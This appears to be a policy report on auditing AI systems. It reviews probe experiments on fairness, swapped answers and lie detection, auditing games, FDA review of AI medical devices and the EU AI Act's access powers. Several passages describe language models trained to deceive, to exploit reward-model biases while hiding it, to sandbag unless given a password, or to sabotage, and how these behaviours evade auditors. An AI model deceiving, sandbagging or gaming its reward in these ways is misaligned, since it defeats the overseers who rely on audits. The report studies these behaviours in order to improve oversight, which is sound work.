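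In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. They rewarded some classifiers for a wide gap and penalised others for it, so that the true gaps varied. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

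Access mattered less than the number of queries or the size of the probe. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (the gap itself ranges from 0 to 1). Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access is to be expected, because the outputs alone define the gap.

An auditor with enough queries can compare a lender's approval rates for two groups without a probe or any other view of the model's internals. Submitting 5,000 test applicants from each group takes 10,000 queries and gives the difference in approval rates with a standard error of at most one percentage point.

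### Detecting swapped answers

Such an audit relies on the answers being genuine. In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by running the model on a different input and reporting that answer. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, the developer picked a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell swapped answers from honest ones. Its score (the AUROC) is the chance that it rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

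With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains more information about which input the developer used. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that includes probes with a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

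The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side experiment, the developer swapped in the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignored the model's confidence. The raw score was enough to catch nearly every swap, because the model was unusually unsure about those inputs. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the weights could catch either kind of cheating by rerunning the query, without needing a probe.

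A developer swapping the answers an auditor receives is a bigger problem before release than after it. Once a product is public, an auditor can pose as an ordinary customer. Before release, every answer comes through the developer, so an ex-interim audit may need more access than an ex-post audit of the same question.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asked it whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

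| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 1,800 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

The scores are averages across the four models with the largest probe. More transcripts can sometimes make up for less access. An auditor with 1,800 transcripts and only the text does about as well (0.850) as one with 560 transcripts and the word probabilities (0.847). But more transcripts could not fully replace the first hidden layer. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer were better than 3,000 without it.

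Access beyond that layer and extra computing capacity both added little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and a simple logistic regression did about as well as the best probe. With text alone and a small probe, the score was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule that sets the right level of access for one model may be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested three: denying knowledge of an answer to a user with harmful intentions, choosing a wrong answer for such a user, and misdescribing one's own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these new kinds. More access lowered the scores for deliberately wrong choices, from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the layers for Llama, and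 from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral. Access still helped with some other lies. For denials of knowledge, Mistral's score rose from 0.41 with text alone to 0.68 with full access.

When the probe could use hidden layers, training it on more transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to detect the effects of the instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for other reasons. An auditor will rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter most, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to real audits than 0.99.

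### The hidden-objective auditing game

Goyal and colleagues' auditors did not receive weights, training data or internal documents. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had tested the value of such access with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a second model that scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for replies that recommend films. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this training.

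Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence for the value of access.

How the model was trained explains much of this result. Marks and colleagues taught the model to conceal its aim in its replies, but the documents describing the biases were still in the training data. An auditor who noticed an odd habit, such as film recommendations in unrelated replies, could search the data for it and find the explanation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI agents play the same game. The agents won mainly by searching the training data and examining the model's internals. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised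 this to 42%.

In the original game, Marks and colleagues used a black-box method in which the model continued a passage about an AI assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of the samples revealed information about the model's biases. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama and trained it to resist questioning, the same method revealed almost nothing. They did find an internal feature that became active when the model exploited various biases, but they did not test whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

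Only one team was limited to queries, so the game can't separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck. It also favoured teams with training data, because the data described the flaw in plain words. Real data may contain no such description, and process access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a flaw. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that screening can miss training data that makes a model misaligned.

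### Later tests with wider access

A later game shows how hard an audit can be even with access to a model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the question contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

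A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours trying to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations, but they classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Black-box methods failed because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. The probes gave better evidence, but the quirks caused false positives.

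The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and they finished with two out of five correct. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, so the result is more encouraging for testing dangerous capabilities than for detecting deception, as long as the auditor is allowed to train the model.

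*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general need for deep access. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others, and never matched the best black-box tools overall. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

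This weakens the case for sharing activations more than the case for sharing training data, because the investigator could not search the training data. The investigator also used its tools poorly. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to programming problems, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might gain more from the same access.

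Much of the difficulty in these experiments comes from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

### Which audits are cheap

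Outsiders can cheaply check rules about a model's outputs, such as a limit on the gap in approval rates or a requirement for how a lender performs in a simulated recession, if they can make many queries and have some assurance that the answers are genuine. Getting that assurance before release, or finding out what is hidden in a model, may require access to activations, weights or training data, and people who know how to use them.

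The lie-detection task needed little computation. Goyal and colleagues ran about 20,800 transcripts through the four language models and recorded the models' activations in 2.4 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised chip). They could do this because all four models have public weights. For a private model, most of the cost comes from negotiating access, protecting the developer's information and paying skilled auditors.

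Auditors also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four people working a full week would spend 160 hours, as much as Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent on their unsuccessful first round. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with so little time usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deeper access might go largely unused. An EU code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

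The resources needed for inspection in the lender example therefore depend on the question, and the questions that need the most resources also tend to get the least reliable answers. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing capacity together for each type of audit. A developer would then not have to hand over its most sensitive material for an audit that only needs more queries.

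### Trade secrets, privacy and copying

Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data, or help someone copy the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients might let someone recover some of its parameters. (Gradients measure how the model's results respond to small changes.) Auditors who test safeguards also learn how to get around them, and attackers could use those findings if they leaked. An auditor who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising auditors takes staff time and may delay a release.

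Some of these risks exist even without deeper access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it.

While lobbying on the EU's draft AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The experiments support it for fairness gaps, but not for swapped answers or the hidden-objective game.

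In response to security concerns, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tools through a controlled interface. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

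Secure rooms seem the most convincing answer, since they need no new technology. The case for controlled interfaces is less settled. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing certain combinations of internal numbers could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, and suggest a process for developers to challenge particular requests. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably contain the risks, but they rely mainly on practice in other industries, where a leak does not usually let a competitor copy the entire product.

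A developer may also be able to give an auditor much less than full access. Goyal and colleagues gave their lie-detection probes only a summary of each layer's activations, averaged over the reply and compressed from at least 5,120 numbers to 256. One such summary provided most of the benefit. A developer could supply these summaries for transcripts that the auditor chose, without handing over the weights. The auditor would still have to trust that the summaries were genuine, and could not use them to investigate the training data.

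## AI medical devices: review before sale by the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA reviews medical devices as well as drugs, and software counts as a device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. A company therefore needs the agency's permission before selling a program that spots strokes in brain scans. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* dates the earliest AI-enabled device to 1995. By September 2026, the FDA's public list of such devices had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

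This long record has made the FDA a model for wider proposals. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set standards for them and approve the most dangerous ones before sale. Advocates of mandatory approval for frontier models have since proposed a similar approach.

### What a developer submits

A developer can consult the FDA before it finishes testing a device. It can file a "Pre-Submission" asking for written comments on its plans, such as the design of a clinical study or the accuracy the device should reach. This step is voluntary, but the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* lists 4,502 such requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

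The application starts with the device's intended use, which covers what it does, for which patients, and who will act on its results. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that an AI developer also describe where its scans or records came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, and who decided the correct answer for each case. The developer should explain how it kept test cases separate from training cases, since testing a model on cases it has already seen overstates how well it performs. It should also show that the patients in the data resemble those on whom doctors will use the device.

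The developer then describes the model, its training, and how it chose the score at which the device raises an alarm. It reports accuracy on the test cases, with margins of error and separate results for groups such as women, older patients or people scanned on a particular machine. If doctors will rely on the device's output, the developer may also have to test how well doctors work with it. The guidance includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model and its limits.

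Design records make up the rest. The developer submits the software's requirements, a diagram of its structure, test reports and a list of known bugs. It keeps fuller records of its design decisions on its own premises, where an FDA inspector can read them.

The FDA learns a good deal about how a device is developed, but mostly from documents. Its reviewers do not usually run the model, so they depend on the developer's own tests. Casper and colleagues criticized the opposite situation, in which auditors could query a model but saw little else. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the final version is on the agency's B-list of documents it will publish if resources allow.

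### Three routes to the market

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on its route to market. For 510(k) clearance, the developer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The developer of a new stroke detector might compare it with an older one on stored scans. The law does not require a new trial on patients.

De Novo classification is for a type of device that has no equivalent on sale but whose risks the FDA can control with general rules and some conditions specific to that type. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other developers can cite the device as the equivalent in their own 510(k) applications.

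Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The developer has to prove that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. This is the only route that normally includes an inspection of the developer's facilities before the decision. The FDA's report lists "approvable pending good manufacturing practice inspection" as a possible outcome only for premarket approval. Since software needs little manufacturing, an inspector would look mainly at how the company designs, tests and corrects it.

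The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The targets and staff hours are for the 2025 fiscal year.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Review target | Staff time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 95% within 90 days | 104 hours |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 70% within 150 days | 717 hours |
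| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 90% within 180 days (320 with an advisory committee) | 2,077 hours |

When the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,247 entries, FDA Law Blog found that 1,195 of them (96%) had come through 510(k), the least demanding route. So the FDA allowed almost every AI device onto the US market after less than three weeks of one person's work and without a routine inspection of the developer. A premarket approval takes about one person-year.

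Developers wait much longer for a decision than the FDA spends on review. The FDA's targets count only the days when it has the application, not the time the developer takes to answer questions. An analysis by the investment bank BTIG found that 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026 (MedTech Dive, 2026). Premarket approval took almost 599 days, although a few very slow cases raised that average.

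The FDA's figures for premarket approval are lower. According to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), applications from the 2024 fiscal year that did not go to an advisory committee took an average of 320 days, including 149 days when the FDA was waiting for the developer. The gap probably arises because BTIG measured the time to approval, whereas the FDA measures the time to a formal decision, which may be a refusal. None of these figures is specific to AI devices.

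### Charging developers for the review

In the lender example, the regulator bore the whole cost of an inspection, but the FDA passes much of the cost of device review on to industry. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, fees covered 60% of the $682.6 million cost in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 48% in 2021, and taxpayers covered the rest. The FDA pools the fees, so a company's payment is not tied to its own review. About two thirds of the fee revenue comes from an annual charge for registering each establishment, not from applications.

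These accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of a review. The average employee in the programme costs $222,344 a year in payroll, or about $106 an hour. At that rate, staff time costs about $11,000 for a 510(k) and $221,000 for a premarket approval, excluding offices, computing and other overheads. The standard 510(k) fee more than covers the staff time, but the small-business fee does not.

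That discount matters because many applicants are small businesses, which pay a quarter of the standard review fee. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a fact sheet on the next fee agreement, states that 51% of companies submitting 510(k)s and 81% of those submitting De Novo requests qualified as small businesses. The annual registration charge of $13,785 is not discounted, so a small company with one 510(k) device pays more to register than for the review. The FDA can waive the charge after the first year, but only if the company shows financial hardship.

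Delay probably costs small firms more than the fees do. A start-up with expenses of $200,000 a month spends about $1 million in 156 days. A BTIG analyst said in MedTech Dive that smaller companies care about timing because it determines how long their capital has to last.

A developer can avoid the FDA's 510(k) fee by applying through an outside organisation that the FDA has accredited. The organisation does the main review and charges for it, and the FDA makes the final decision. According to the FDA, Congress created this programme in 1997 to speed up reviews.

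Fees may also affect the FDA's priorities. In return for them, the agency accepted 25 review goals, all of which concern speed. It therefore has a reason to keep reviews short, since it answers to its funders for late reviews but not for devices that fail later. Trunzo (2025), writing for the device makers' association AdvaMed, rightly stresses that fees "are not a guarantee of approval", and the FDA does turn applications down.

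### Agreeing on updates in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a model after release. A change that could significantly affect safety or performance normally requires a new application, which costs another $28,653 for a 510(k) device. For a device with premarket approval, even a minor change can require a $44,571 supplement, and a significant one can cost $95,510 or more.

A predetermined change control plan lets a developer make planned changes to a device without a new application, as long as the FDA has accepted the plan and the developer follows it. In the plan, which forms part of an earlier application, the developer lists the changes it expects to make and assesses the risks. For each change, it sets out what new data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what accuracy the new version must reach and how it will inform users. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations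 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the details. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

For example, the maker of a stroke detector could get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the new version misses no more strokes in testing than the old one.

With such a plan, the FDA examines a method once instead of examining every version. It relies on the developer to run the tests properly and report the results honestly, and may not look at a particular update unless it conducts an inspection or something goes wrong. For updates, this comes close to a harm-triggered audit. The trade-off seems sensible when a developer can predict its changes and measure their effects, as it usually can with a single-purpose device.

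### Recalls and missing clinical validation

The best-known evidence on whether the review works is a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to record whether each device had a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data, or no reported clinical study.

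Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. (A recall can mean repairing a product, for instance with a software update, as well as withdrawing it.) Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with about 2 for the others.

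Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure could overstate how early recalls tend to come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The letter's survival estimates, which allow for this, also show that first recalls were more common in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, and another 3.1% over the next two years together.

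The link between validation and recalls is harder to interpret. A company may have run a study that the public summary leaves out. The analysis did not adjust for how many units of a device were in use, and a fault in a popular product is more likely to be discovered. This could partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Twenty-seven of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of the AI would probably not have caught.

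A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, examined 903 AI-enabled devices and also found that recalls were more likely when information on clinical studies was missing. It adds only a little support, since the two studies must cover many of the same devices. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the uncertainty range of 0.97 to 10.7 is also consistent with no effect.

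The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the numbers in the *JAMA Health Forum* letter. It did not say which numbers it doubted. This is a weak reply, since the letter used the FDA's own public records.

Both studies cover only devices that passed the review, so they cannot show how many bad devices it kept off the market. The FDA's quarterly figures show that it does reject some applications. It judged 14 of 69 premarket applications from the 2023 fiscal year "not approvable", again excluding those that went to an advisory committee. Among the 510(k)s from 2024, its office for neurological devices rejected 21 of the 268 it decided. These figures are not limited to AI devices, and they do not show whether the FDA rejected the right ones.

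Clinical testing before sale would also miss some problems. A 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that AI programs with strong results before sale often do worse in varied real-world settings.

### Is the review too light or too slow?

Lee and colleagues think the review is too light. They suggest that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming evidence. Tinglong Dai, the letter's senior researcher, said in Optometry Times (2025) that "we've got to test them on real people". Clearances that lapse look like the better compromise because useful devices would still reach patients quickly, but those patients would bear the risk until the evidence arrived.

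In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Diana Zuckerman argues that 510(k) fees are too small to pay for a review that is both thorough and fast, and that either the fees or the review times therefore have to rise.

Companies complain of delay. The FDA responds that it has met, or is on track to meet, 46 of its 48 performance goals for 2023 to 2025. One of the two it missed was for the total time a 510(k) takes, which averaged 139 days for 2024 applications against a target of 124. Staffing has also been a problem. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and was trying to hire more than 2,000 people in 2026.

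The complaints that FDA review is too slow and that it is not thorough enough can both be right. A 510(k) review takes about five months but uses only about 104 hours of staff time, so most of that time is not spent examining the device. With more reviewers, the FDA could probably examine devices more closely and still decide sooner.

The changes of 2026 deal more with cost and speed than with evidence. Under the draft fee agreement for 2028 to 2032, which depends on Congress renewing the programme in 2027, the FDA would lower application fees, let small US firms skip the registration charge without proving hardship, and spend more on expertise in AI and software. MedTech Dive reports that the time goals would stay much the same, at 285 days for premarket approval and 112 for a 510(k) by the end of the period. None of the changes in the FDA's fact sheet would require developers to test AI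 devices on patients. New quality management rules, which ECA Academy's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* lists among the changes for 2026, affect how companies run and document their design work, not how much clinical evidence they need.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to review

The FDA can judge a medical device against its stated use. A company that claims its program finds strokes can test it on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses and count the missed strokes and false alarms. Radiology may dominate the FDA's list of AI devices partly because stored images with known diagnoses make such tests easy.

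A general-purpose model has no single use to test. It may write software, discuss symptoms and answer questions about chemistry, and users will find uses that the developer never considered. The FDA has little experience with such systems. As of September 2026, it had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model, according to *The Medical Futurist*'s *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

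The FDA's two main ways of saving effort would also work badly for frontier models. Clearance by similarity relies on similar products having similar risks, but a new frontier model may closely resemble its predecessor in design and still have dangerous abilities the predecessor lacked. A change control plan requires the developer to predict what an update will do, which is difficult if updates can produce unexpected abilities.

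Money is less of an obstacle. Even premarket approval uses only about $221,000 of staff time, which is little for a company that trains frontier models, and a regulator would have far fewer such models to review than the thousands of devices the FDA handles each year. Deciding what a model would have to do to pass is harder. A regulator could avoid that decision by reviewing particular products built on a model, such as a program that reads scans, but that would leave the model's other abilities unexamined.

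## The EU AI Act: self-assessment first, inspection as a reserve power

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, leaves most pre-release checks to the developer. A European authority will usually see a developer's records only if it asks for them, whereas the FDA reads an application for every AI device it allows onto the market. The Act regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act and postponed parts of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

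### Who checks a high-risk system

The Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives credit scoring, CV-sorting software and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples. Some systems count as high-risk because they are used in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or policing. Others are part of products that need safety certification under other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

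Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Gillis and colleagues call some of these mandates, which prescribe conduct, such as using representative data. Others are evaluation obligations, which require a firm to follow a process, such as identifying risks. Evaluation obligations are harder for an outsider to enforce, because a firm can complete the process and still judge the risk badly.

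The provider uses a conformity assessment to show that it has met the requirements. Under Annex VI, it carries out the assessment itself and needs no outside approval. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark used on other European products, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

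Under Annex VII, an outside certifier called a notified body examines the system. National authorities approve notified bodies to certify products, and most are private organisations. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee, which gives the body some reason to be lenient.

Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas always assess themselves. A European lender therefore faces no outside inspection before using a new credit model, although lending is the case Gillis and colleagues used to test the value of such inspections. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or equivalent technical specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

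For products, the provider follows the procedure in existing product law. A stroke detector would normally go to a notified body that already certifies medical devices, which would also check the AI requirements. Where product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following standards, it can still do so under the amended Act if it also follows standards covering the AI requirements.

A provider can also decide that a system used in an Annex III area falls outside the high-risk category because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document the decision and register the system, and an authority may ask to see the reasoning. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to more Annex III areas, but must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity for it.

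### From documents to model parameters

When a notified body examines a system, Annex VII sets the order in which it gets access. The body starts with the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if necessary. It may then ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.

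A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and its request must explain why it needs this access. Trade secret laws still apply. Authorities that check products after release follow a similar order, as does the Commission when it checks general-purpose models.

| | Notified body, before sale | National authority, after sale | Commission, general-purpose models |
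|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Documentation, quality system and, where relevant, datasets | Documentation and, where relevant, datasets | Documentation and written answers |
| May go on to | Further evidence and tests | Tests and audits | Its own evaluation of the model |
| Deepest access | Trained model and parameters | Source code | Source code and other technical access |

This order saves effort because the most demanding step comes last, and most cases should never need it. Suppose that a notified body takes 10 days to read the documents and another 100 to examine the model, and that the documents leave doubts about one system in five. Doing both for every system would take 110 days per system, while examining the model only when doubts remain would take an average of 30. This order also limits how often a provider has to expose its most valuable material.

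Providing datasets before parameters fits some of the experimental evidence on access, because the training data gave auditors their best clues in the hidden-objective game. But the saving from holding inspection in reserve depends on problems showing up in the documents. If a developer does not know about a flaw, or conceals it, the paperwork may look fine, and the notified body will struggle to justify a request for the model, even though these are the audits that most need deep access.

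The notified body can also find problems late. If it refuses a certificate because the training data were unsuitable, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, which a check on the data before training would have avoided. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, much as in the FDA's change control plans.

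A developer that wants an authority's view earlier can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where the authority supervises development and testing under an agreed plan. This is ex-interim scrutiny, but it is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2027. It also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

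### Checks after release

National market surveillance authorities police high-risk systems once they are on sale. Providers must give them any documentation and datasets they need. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess a system's compliance and tests and audits based on the other material have failed to settle the question. General EU product law also lets them inspect premises without notice and acquire products under a false identity, which makes it hard for a provider to alter the answers they receive.

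If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

In practice this should work much like a harm-triggered audit, although an authority does not have to wait for harm. The self-assessment makes an audit possible because the provider must keep its documentation for ten years. This documentation covers the records that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted firms to preserve, though not always the datasets themselves. Self-assessment can therefore be useful even if providers judge their own systems poorly, because it forces them to write down what they knew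 and did before anything went wrong.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Most of these providers must keep technical documentation, and all must publish a summary of their training data. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model during training. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

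Article 91 lets the Commission demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

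A provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That would deter many ordinary violations, but it is small compared with the damage the rules on systemic risk are meant to prevent. As in the lender example with weak penalties, the power to block a product may matter more than fines.

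Blocking a model from the market has limits too. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin calls market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model concerned and is using another (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A ban on sales also puts little pressure on a company that only uses a model internally.

It is unclear how early the Commission can use these powers. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they allow evaluation before release, but Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares there is no consensus on how they apply to models still in testing. The disagreement comes from the Act's exclusion for research and testing.

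### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Providers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

Under the code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to the model to look for missed risks.

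This is the closest the EU comes to routine outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Both exceptions are understandable, since testing a minor update from scratch would waste scarce evaluators' time, but the company initially decides whether each applies, and it also selects the evaluators. The AI Office can challenge these decisions, but mostly after release, because signatories don't have to give it their detailed report on a model until they place that model on the market.

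Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, show that when a company uses a model but never sells it, the regulator mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which the code describes as "high-level", and reports of serious incidents. The regulator could use its formal powers to ask for more, but it would first have to know that the model exists. Kwon and Casper also note that companies decide when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. An internal model that changes a little every day might never reach that point.

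### Costs, staff and postponed duties

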